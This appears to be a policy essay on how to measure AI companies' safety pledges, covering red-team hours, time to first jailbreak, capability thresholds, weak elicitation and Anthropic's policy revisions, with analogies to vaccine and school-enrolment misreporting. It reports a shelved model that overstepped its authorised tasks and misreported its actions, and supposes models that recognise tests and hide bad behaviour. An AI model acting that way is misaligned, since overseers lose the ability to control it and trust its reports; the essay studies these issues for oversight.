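Auditors would also need to see nearly all of a company's chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that they would have to check both that the visible chips are doing what the company reports and that there are no hidden ones. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a fuller version of the proposal, argues that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat. If this means 6 per cent of total capacity, an auditor could distinguish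 a share of 64 per cent from one of 19 per cent, but the error would be larger than the 4 per cent that the example company initially devotes to safety and other non-capabilities research.

The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) makes a more direct proposal. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra scores 169 on it. Linking the share to capability is a good idea because the commitment then grows with the danger. The 25 per cent figure is less convincing. It comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of construction costs, but those plants spend the money to meet specific safety requirements. An AI company that copied the percentage without the requirements could spend the same share and get much less safety.

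The timing of the effort matters as well. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, moving capacity from customers to safety research lowers it to 51 per cent, and if it is 25 per cent, to 14 per cent, provided that much of the move comes early. OpenAI's wording allowed nearly all the work to be done in the final year. Gan also finds that a company loses little by committing to a fixed share before it knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also advances capabilities. But the model assumes that safety research produces useful knowledge, so it cannot show whether a company that met its quota would do useful research.

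### Who spends the hours

Similarly, two companies could each report 1,000 red-team hours for very different testing. One might pay general contractors by the hour to type requests into its public chatbot. The other might hire chemists and security specialists, explain how its safeguards work, and pay a large bonus for each serious failure they find.

Testers' skill can greatly affect how many jailbreaks they find. The non-profit FAR.AI tested four companies' models for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as those that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks found by about ten for some models.

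Access matters because a tester whose account is suspended after a few refused requests will not learn much. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Evaluators could use such access to find out how a company spends its red-team hours, although "employee-like" does not specify which systems they can see.

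Testers paid by the hour earn the same whether or not they find anything, and they may worry that a company will not rehire people who delay its releases. A bonus for each serious failure they find gives them a reason to keep looking. The company should also publish how many failures the testers found, how serious these were, and how many it fixed before release. Without those results, readers who see a report of 1,000 hours of testing can't tell whether the safeguards were strong, the testers were weak, or the testers found 50 failures and the company ignored them.

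When Anthropic tested a set of filters for dangerous requests and answers, it published more about the red-teaming effort than most companies do. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months trying to find a universal jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000, and that none succeeded.

### What 3,000 clean hours can show

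The earlier reasoning about years without a catastrophe also applies to hours without a failure. If testers find serious failures at an average rate of λ per hour, and each hour is an independent try with the same chance of success, the probability of finding none in N hours is

e^(−λN)

If λ is more than about 3/N, this probability is below 5 per cent, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So after N clean hours, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 3/N per hour.

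If red-teamers find no serious failures in 3,000 hours, the upper limit on the failure rate is one per 1,000 hours. Attackers with the same skill could still find about ten serious failures in 10,000 hours.

| Clean hours of testing | Upper limit on the rate | Failures still possible in 10,000 attacker hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 hours | 300 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 hours | 30 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 10 |
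| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 |

Ten is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. But attackers share what they find, so a single failure can be enough. To be 95 per cent confident that 10,000 attacker hours had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing a failure, a company would need about 580,000 hours of red-teaming without one, or roughly 290 people working full time for a year.

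In its next test, in February 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version of its filters to the public, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them passed all eight stages of the challenge, one of them using a universal jailbreak. The first test's result was consistent with up to about four universal jailbreaks in that many hours, so finding one did not contradict it. The comparison is only rough because Anthropic had changed the filters and the testers were different people.

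### When the assumptions fail

The limit of 3/N relies on several assumptions, and most of the ways they fail make it too optimistic.

Attackers may be more skilled than the testers. If they find failures ten times as fast, 3,000 test hours with no reported failures are consistent with up to 100 failures in 10,000 attacker hours, instead of ten. Testers may also fail to recognise or report what they find. If they report only half of it, the limit doubles to 200.

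Red-team hours may overlap, just as evaluations do, if 300 people with ten hours each start with the same obvious ideas. Attacks that take a long time to find are an even bigger problem. If a weakness takes an expert seven hours to find, 3,000 people with an hour each will probably all miss it. The record will then contain no successful attacks, even though one expert could break the model in a day.

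The released model may also differ from the one tested. After a small fix, hours spent testing the old version still provide some evidence, but counting all of them towards the new version would overstate it. A company can choose which results to publish. If failures occur on average once per 1,000 hours of testing, a 1,000-hour campaign has a 37 per cent chance of finding none. A company that ran ten such campaigns would have about a 99 per cent chance of at least one clean result to publish.

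Automation makes hours a less meaningful measure of red-teaming effort. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to AISI's own summary. Running such a program overnight takes hardly any human time, so for automated attacks it makes more sense to count computing costs than hours.

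The limit can also be too pessimistic. Real attackers may know less than professional testers, and the company may suspend their accounts before they get far. A company can claim credit for suspensions only if it has tested how quickly it catches attackers.

### Time to the first serious failure

A company can report how long testers took to find the first serious failure, which is a much better measure of how strong the safeguards are than the total hours testers worked. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart, that were both tested on whether they would help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first system and more than seven hours for the second. A company could have met a pledge of 200 hours of red-teaming with either system.

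| Tester | What it tested | Time or cost to the first serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Earlier system, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| AISI | System released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| AISI, 2026 | OpenAI's newest chatbot, hacking advice | About 6 hours |
| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5, all areas tested | $58 |
| FAR.AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

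The third result comes from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI measured expert time, while FAR.AI estimated what it would cost a low-effort attacker to find a failure with its own tools, so the rows are not a ranking.

AISI has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, so a simple pass or fail would hide all the progress visible in how long those jailbreaks take to find. Safeguards also do not improve automatically as models do. AISI found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attacks, and it attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences. Effort therefore matters, even though a count of hours measures it poorly.

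A single time is a noisy measurement. If the expert had the same chance of success in every minute, a result of seven hours would be compatible with a true average from about two hours to more than ten days of continuous work. The fortyfold difference between AISI's two systems is probably not just luck, since two equally strong systems would produce a gap that large in the same direction only about 2 per cent of the time. But the true improvement could be much smaller or larger than fortyfold. With five independent teams, the range for the true average would narrow to between about half and three times the measured average. Experts who work through a list of ideas are probably more consistent than this calculation assumes.

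Companies can also increase the time needed to jailbreak a model in one area and neglect the rest. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that this took about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A company that published only the first figure would be accurately reporting its best-defended area and leaving out the others. As with the water indicator, it should report the lowest time across an agreed list of risks. The result also applies only to the kind of access that AISI tested. Davies found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were about 15 times easier to break.

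A model that takes a long time to jailbreak may still be dangerous. If it could help someone start an epidemic, seven hours of expert work is not much protection. A quick jailbreak is also not always a serious threat, since AISI warns that a model's answers to harmful requests may be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

Finally, a company could get a longer time just by hiring poor testers. One check is to give the same team an older model that experts can break in 10 minutes. If the team needs a week, its time on the new model is weak evidence of how hard that model is to break.

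A pledge could combine both measures by making the required hours depend on what the testers find. AISI has released a tool that continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise. Similarly, a company could promise to keep red-teaming the final version of a model until qualified testers have gone 300 hours without a serious failure. A model with weak safeguards would then need more testing than one with strong safeguards. The company could say with 95 per cent confidence that comparable attackers would need at least 100 hours on average to cause a serious failure, provided that it restarted the count after every such failure and published the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

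## Threshold pledges and the incentive not to cross them

Under a threshold pledge, a company's obligations depend on what its model can do, whereas a promise of 1,000 hours of red-teaming requires the same hours for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. Announcing the third version of its safety framework, Anthropic (2026) describes such if-then promises as a way to deal with risks that do not exist yet but could appear quickly. The company can agree to expensive precautions before anyone has to pay for them.

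A complete threshold pledge has four parts. For biological weapons, the measure of risk might be how much a model helps people with a basic science degree plan an attack. The trigger is the amount of help at which the company's duty begins. The required safeguard might be filters that block dangerous answers. The fourth part is a reason to believe that the filters keep the risk tolerable, such as a record of skilled testers failing to get past them.

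Threshold pledges often lack a measurable standard for the safeguards they require. Stelling and colleagues found that no company had one for its safeguards against misuse. Without such a standard, a company whose model crosses the threshold can install filters that an expert can bypass in ten minutes and still keep its pledge.

### What a line does to effort

The first Millennium Development Goal indicator was the poverty headcount, the share of people living on less than a dollar a day. Suppose the poverty line is an income of 100, a country has two poor people with incomes of 95 and 40, and the government has five units of aid. Giving the aid to the person at 95 lifts them to the line and halves the headcount, while giving it to the person at 40, who needs it far more, leaves the headcount unchanged.

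The MDG list also included the poverty gap, which measures how far below the line people are. In this example the total shortfall is 5 + 60 = 65, and it falls to 60 whoever gets the aid, so a government judged by the gap has no reason to prefer the person at 95. Economists sometimes square each shortfall to give more weight to the poorest. The total then starts at 3,625 and falls by 25 if the aid goes to the person at 95, but by 575 if it goes to the person at 40.

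An AI threshold has the same effect on effort, except that a government wants people to cross its threshold, while an AI company saves money if its model stays below. If the trigger is 50, a company may have to do months of work when its model scores 51 but none when it scores 49. A rise from 51 to 90 adds no further duties unless there is another threshold in between.

A graded measure would add up how far a model's ability in each area exceeds the highest level at which the company has shown that its safeguards work. Suppose the excess is 5 points in hacking and 60 in biology. A count of unprotected areas would fall by half if the company dealt with hacking and ignored biology. With the graded measure, five points of progress in either area would reduce the total equally. Squaring the excesses before adding them would give more weight to progress in biology, which makes sense if harm grows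 faster than the score.

Companies could also scale the required safeguard with the model's ability. For example, a company could promise that an expert will need at least one hour to jailbreak the model for every point of ability above 30. A model at 40 would need safeguards that withstand an expert for 10 hours, and a model at 60 would need 30 hours.

Grading is harder for AI than for poverty. A dollar is the same unit at any income, but a rise from 45 to 50 on a hacking test may matter much more than a rise from 35 to 40. Some responses also can't be graded, since a company either delays a release or doesn't. The practical compromise is probably to set several thresholds close together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds, with lighter duties, before the company's main one for AI that automates research.

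### When the developer runs the test

An AI developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may have to delay a product, whereas a statistical office does not lose money when it finds more poor people.

Suppose a model's true ability is 60 and the trigger is 50. The developer's testers give the model few tools and little time, so they elicit only 70 per cent of its ability. The model scores 0.7 × 60 = 42, and the pledge requires no action. With elicitation this weak, a model's true ability could be as high as 71 without reaching the trigger. The developer reported its test result honestly, so this is hollow compliance rather than misreporting.

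Better testing may cost a company far less than the result would. Suppose another month of elicitation would cost $2 million and recover 90 per cent of the ability, giving a reading of 54. That reading would cross the line, delaying the release and costing $200 million in sales. A company that cared only about complying would therefore have a financial reason to skip the extra month.

A graded duty would reduce but not remove this temptation. Under the rule of one hour per point above 30, a reading of 42 would still require safeguards that last 12 hours, although the true figure of 60 would require 30 hours.

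This bias can arise without anyone planning it, because people tend to check an unwelcome result more carefully than a convenient one. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the tests do recover a model's full ability, which is 52, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. A single test will give a reading below 50 about 34 per cent of the time. If the team, believing it is being diligent, repeats any test that reads 50 or more and accepts the second result, the chance that the model is recorded as below the threshold rises to 57 per cent.

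Weak elicitation has occurred at Anthropic, the company with the oldest framework. In its log of policy changes, the company admits that some evaluations in the first year lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). It thought it unlikely that this had hidden much. The admission is not evidence that anyone weakened the tests on purpose, and a company less interested in elicitation might not have noticed or disclosed the problem.

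### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. The company said it would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

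*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how an exception to the promise widened. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival likely to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, extended it to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The pause was therefore conditional in principle, but the condition was in a footnote. Many people took the promise to be binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

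The policy did lead to stronger safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make biological or chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. ASL-3 included filters on requests and answers, and tighter security against theft. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters. This is the company's own account, but the filters exist, and hundreds of outsiders have tested them.

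Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard it was about to apply. Version 2.2 of its policy, dated 14 May, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that dangerous users were more likely to get unguarded access through a jailbreak. The argument may be correct, but people are likely to doubt a company's reasons when it revises a safeguard days before it is due.

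AI that does AI research was a harder case. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from a model that pursues its own aims. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement to write an affirmative case.

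### Version 3.0 and its revisions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining ASL-3, from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation for the industry.

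Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic also found the thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. The company considered defining its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, which would have been hollow compliance, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

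A further reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a line, since crossing one would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic, a leading developer, has therefore recognised in its own policy the problem shown in the worked example.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall risk from its models and explaining its reasons for going ahead. METR has since reviewed part of one. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it does not regard as binding. One goal was to build an internal system that finds at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the participants combined in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws). Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it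 completed this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. That is a good sign for non-binding goals, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

The company has revised the policy four times since February.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the line for automated AI research; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
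| 3.2 | 29 April | Allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the line for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Redefines the line for automated AI research again; limits the guaranteed readers of unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

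Version 3.4 was still the current one on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026).

In version 3.0, a model crossed the weapons line by giving significant help towards a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. To cross the new line, a model must do more, substituting for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, but the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether a model will cross the new line sooner or later than the old one.

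The research threshold can now be crossed in two ways. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling is a demanding test because two years of progress must fit into one. If models normally advance each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, they would have to advance by the equivalent of an 81-fold increase.

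Suppose AI tools made research three times as productive, but a shortage of chips or some other obstacle cancelled out the gain. Progress would continue at its old speed, so this trigger would not apply. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that AI which merely offsets a slowdown doesn't qualify. The distinction is sensible, but it means AI could take over a large share of the company's research before the model crosses the threshold.

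### Was Anthropic right to drop the pledge?

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Or it could have dropped the pledge, explained why and published more, which they prefer. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

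Williams and Freund still have several concerns. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, while a company that publishes a report admitting to a high risk will probably attract less scrutiny. Other companies may copy the weaker promise without copying the reports. Anthropic also still writes its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest firmer promises that Anthropic could keep on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for the goals in its Roadmap.

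The argument from competition depends on how much a pause would increase the risk from rivals, which is hard to estimate. Suppose a careful company adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a careless rival adds 10. If the careful company pauses, its 2 points disappear. The pause makes the world less safe only if it leads the rival to add more than 2 extra points, perhaps because the rival wins the careful company's customers or no longer benefits from its safety research. A pause could also lower the rival's risk by convincing governments that the danger is real, and Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal.

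If coordination is the problem, they argue, Anthropic should also push harder for regulation. The company has since done so. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also defends the company's wider strategy of a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good practices because recruits and customers ask for them.

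Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's best practice is still "woefully inadequate". On this view, a company is not justified in speeding up AI to spread such practices.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, with some citing their competitors' behaviour. The institute's reviewers objected to a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to restore its pledge. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

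Russell's description goes too far in Anthropic's case, because the policy gives conditional permission rather than setting out a plan. It allows a release when the risk across the industry is high, but Anthropic must then explain its reasons publicly. If those reasons rest largely on the risk that rivals already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to treat the grades with caution, but the change in wording is easy to confirm, and Anthropic acknowledges it.

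### Releases that companies held back

Developers sometimes act on bad results from their own tests. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

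OpenAI gave up a product it expected to be better, so the incentive to ignore bad news is not overwhelming. The case is weaker evidence for threshold pledges, because the evaluations measured how the model behaved rather than whether it had reached a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new model to sell, and shelving one version is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development.

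Other companies could also compare each new model with its predecessor, since this can reveal worse behaviour even when tests miss some of it. Suppose the old model exceeds its authority in 10 per cent of tasks and the new one in 14 per cent, but the tests detect only 70 per cent of this behaviour in either. The measured rates will be 7 and 9.8 per cent, so the new model will still look worse. The comparison fails if the new model is better at recognising tests. If the tests detect only half of its bad behaviour, its measured rate will also be 7 per cent. Even a fair comparison would not establish that the old model was safe enough.

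Two months later, Anthropic delayed a model even though it had dropped its promise to pause. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that he called six weeks "very substantial" given that American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

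Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors punish every delay.

The episode is some evidence against the argument that a company cannot slow down alone, at least for six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". An outsider could not judge from that sentence in January whether the model had met the standard or the company had simply waited long enough, whereas an if-then pledge would have stated the standard in advance.

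### Making the line harder to avoid

The simplest remedy for weak elicitation is a safety margin. If testers may recover as little as 70 per cent of a model's ability, the company can set the trigger reading at 0.7 × 50 = 35. The reading of 42 in the worked example would then count as a crossing.

The margin also has to cover growth between tests. Suppose a model gains 2 points a month through further training and better tools, and the company tests it every six months. It could gain 12 points before the next test, so the company has to act when its true ability is 38, or a reading of about 27. With tests every three months, the company could wait until the reading reached about 31. The drawback is that some harmless models will trigger the safeguards. For example, a model with a true ability of 35 would trigger them under either schedule if the testers elicited its full ability.

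Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin below its capability threshold. It required the company to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, with tests designed to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase short of the threshold. A model that passed would therefore be at least 1.5-fold short at the next test. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations could not support such confident predictions. That is a fair objection to so precise a number, but uncertainty about where the threshold lies is normally a reason for a wider margin.

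Fixed test dates prevent a company from waiting for a convenient moment to test, but they can make elicitation worse. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because staff were still improving the elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. A pledge could instead set a start date and a minimum effort for testing, and forbid release until the tests are finished. A team that needed three more days would then delay the launch rather than rush the tests or break the pledge.

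The most promising remedy is to treat a threshold as crossed unless the company can show that it has not been. Suppose we know only that testers recover between 60 and 100 per cent of a model's ability. A measured score of 42 then means a true score between 42 and 70, so a threshold of 50 would count as crossed.

| True ability | Share recovered | Share the company can prove | Reading | Possible true ability | Can it rule out 50? |
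|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70% | At least 60% | 42 | 42 to 70 | No |
| 45 | 70% | At least 60% | 32 | 32 to 53 | No |
| 45 | 95% | At least 90% | 43 | 43 to 48 | Yes |
| 25 | 70% | At least 60% | 18 | 18 to 29 | Yes |

This rule reverses the incentive for the developer of the model at 45. If its tests are weak, the developer has to add safeguards that the model does not need, but it can avoid that expense by improving the tests and proving that they are better. To prove this, the developer could train a copy of the model to hide an ability it is known to have and see how much of that ability the testers recover.

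Anthropic in effect followed this rule when it activated ASL-3 in 2025. For automated research in 2026 it followed the rule only partly, publishing the sabotage report but deciding that the model had not crossed the threshold. This may be partly because a company can readily admit doubt when the required response is a filter, but is tempted to resolve the doubt in its own favour when the response is a pause. The rule is therefore best suited to safeguards that a company can deliver, and it will apply to more models as their abilities grow.

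Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a low score, although they usually have less time with the model and know less about it. A pledge should count the highest valid score anyone gets, rather than an average. If the developer gets 42 and an outside team gets 54, the higher score is probably closer to the truth, because testers often miss an ability through weak elicitation but rarely measure one the model lacks. The testers would still have to rule out errors, such as the model having seen the answers during training.

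### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that fears falling behind can promise to act if its rivals do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has two clauses that require a delay, both for models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. In a third clause, Anthropic promises a significant effort to copy any better safeguard that a rival has adopted at a similar cost, but not necessarily a delay.

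None of these clauses requires a delay when one careless rival is close behind, which is probably the most dangerous situation. The requirement that all competitors be safe is also hard to meet. With four competitors, each with an 80 per cent chance of containing the risk, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. If Anthropic also has a 70 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each safe rival, the chance that the clause applies falls to about 10 per cent. These figures are only a guide, because rivals' safety is not independent.

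Williams and Freund identify a less obvious change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals lacked similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. The two designs could lead to the same result with full information, but AI companies know little about one another's safeguards, and without that evidence the company stays at its starting point.

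Climate policy shows a weakness of conditional promises. The EU pledged to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20 per cent by 2020, and by 30 per cent if other rich countries made comparable efforts. It never adopted the higher target. Countries could easily disagree about what counted as "comparable", and no outside body was responsible for deciding whether others had done enough.

An AI pledge that depends on what rivals do should name those rivals, list the public evidence that would satisfy the condition, and let someone outside the company decide whether it has been met. The stronger safeguards should apply by default, so that a company that wants to relax them has to produce the evidence. Even then, a single reckless company could release all the others from their promises, so each company needs some duties that apply whatever the others do.

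Anthropic is trying out one such duty. After it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. A developer cannot shorten the wait by getting a low reading on a danger test, although it still has to decide which models advance the frontier. Two weeks is short enough for a company to accept alone, but it may not be long enough to learn much. If testers need an extra month to raise the reading from 42 to 54, as in the worked example, the wait will end before they find out the model has crossed the threshold.

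## Who reports the number and who checks it

A developer can keep its model below a threshold by testing it weakly or by misreporting the score. A better indicator doesn't prevent misreporting. Preventing it depends on who reports the number, what they gain from a high one, and whether anyone else measures the same thing. A global vaccine programme learned this after paying out about $290 million.

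### Twenty dollars a child

In 2000, GAVI, an international alliance that funds vaccines in poor countries, began paying governments $20 for each additional child who had received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The governments reported the number of children themselves, by adding up figures from clinics.

*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared such reports with household surveys, in which interviewers ask parents about their children's vaccinations and look at the vaccination cards. Neither the parents nor the interviewers earn anything from a higher number. The study covered 193 countries from 1986 to 2006, including 51 that had received rewards from GAVI.

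| | Governments' reports | Household surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Additional children immunised in the 51 countries | 13.9 million | 7.4 million |
| Payment at $20 a child | About $290 million | About $150 million |
| Worldwide coverage, 1999 to 2006 | Rose from 81% to 90% | Rose from 69% to 74% |

GAVI therefore paid about $39 for each additional immunised child counted in the surveys. The programme still coincided with millions of extra immunisations, so not all of the money was wasted.

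The excess came from many governments. Six countries reported about four times their true increase, ten others reported more than double, and 23 overstated it by a smaller factor. Eight countries reported too small an increase and so lost money they had earned. According to the University of Washington, where the researchers worked, officially reported coverage in Niger and Mali was almost 100 per cent, while surveys showed about 50 per cent.

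Lim and colleagues also tested whether the payments widened the gap between reports and surveys. After accounting for lasting differences between countries and worldwide changes over time, they found that the gap grew when GAVI's money arrived. They could not tell why, but some clinics may have kept poor records, and some health workers may have been under pressure to meet their supervisors' targets.

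### Why the audits missed it

GAVI checked countries' figures before it paid rewards. In its Data Quality Audits, outside auditors visited a sample of clinics, recounted the doses in the registers and compared the total with what the clinics had reported. A country passed if the auditors confirmed at least 80 per cent of the reported doses.

These audits compared clinic registers with reports, both written by people whose bosses wanted a high number. They could catch a district office that had inflated its clinics' totals, but not a nurse who wrote down 100 doses after giving 60, because the register and the report would still agree.

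The pass mark was also too loose because GAVI paid for increases in the number of children immunised, and an error of a fifth, though tolerable in a total, can account for a whole increase. Suppose a country immunises 800,000 children in each of two years but reports 1 million in the second. The auditors can confirm 80 per cent of the reported number, so the country passes, and GAVI pays $4 million for 200,000 additional children who were not immunised.

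GAVI later moved its performance payments into its grants for health systems and compared countries' figures with WHO and UNICEF coverage estimates, which take surveys into account. This is an improvement, although those estimates also draw on official reports.

Surveys can miss fully immunised children, because families lose vaccination cards and a parent asked a year later may not remember whether a child had two doses or three. But if surveys missed 10 per cent of these children throughout, the true increase in the 51 countries would be about 8.2 million, still far below 13.9 million. To explain the whole difference, surveys would have had to miss almost half of the additional children, and parents' memories would have had to get worse just as GAVI's payments began.

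### Pupils who exist on paper

School enrolment figures went wrong in a similar way, but the money went to different people. Many African governments abolished school fees and instead paid each school a grant per pupil. Head teachers had nothing to gain from inventing pupils when parents paid, but now each imaginary pupil on the register brought in money.

The Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* compares official school enrolment figures with 46 household surveys from 21 African countries. Before governments abolished school fees, official enrolment was only 2.4 percentage points above the survey figure. Afterwards, the gap grew by roughly another 10 points. If surveys found 70 per cent of children in school, official figures would have shown about 72 per cent before fees were abolished and 82 per cent after.

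Some of this gap could arise without deliberate misreporting, because free schooling encourages parents to enrol children who then rarely attend, and a register can count those children when a survey does not. But in Kenya and Rwanda, two of the worst cases, official and survey figures diverged just as the funding changed, which supports the explanation that the misreporting was deliberate.

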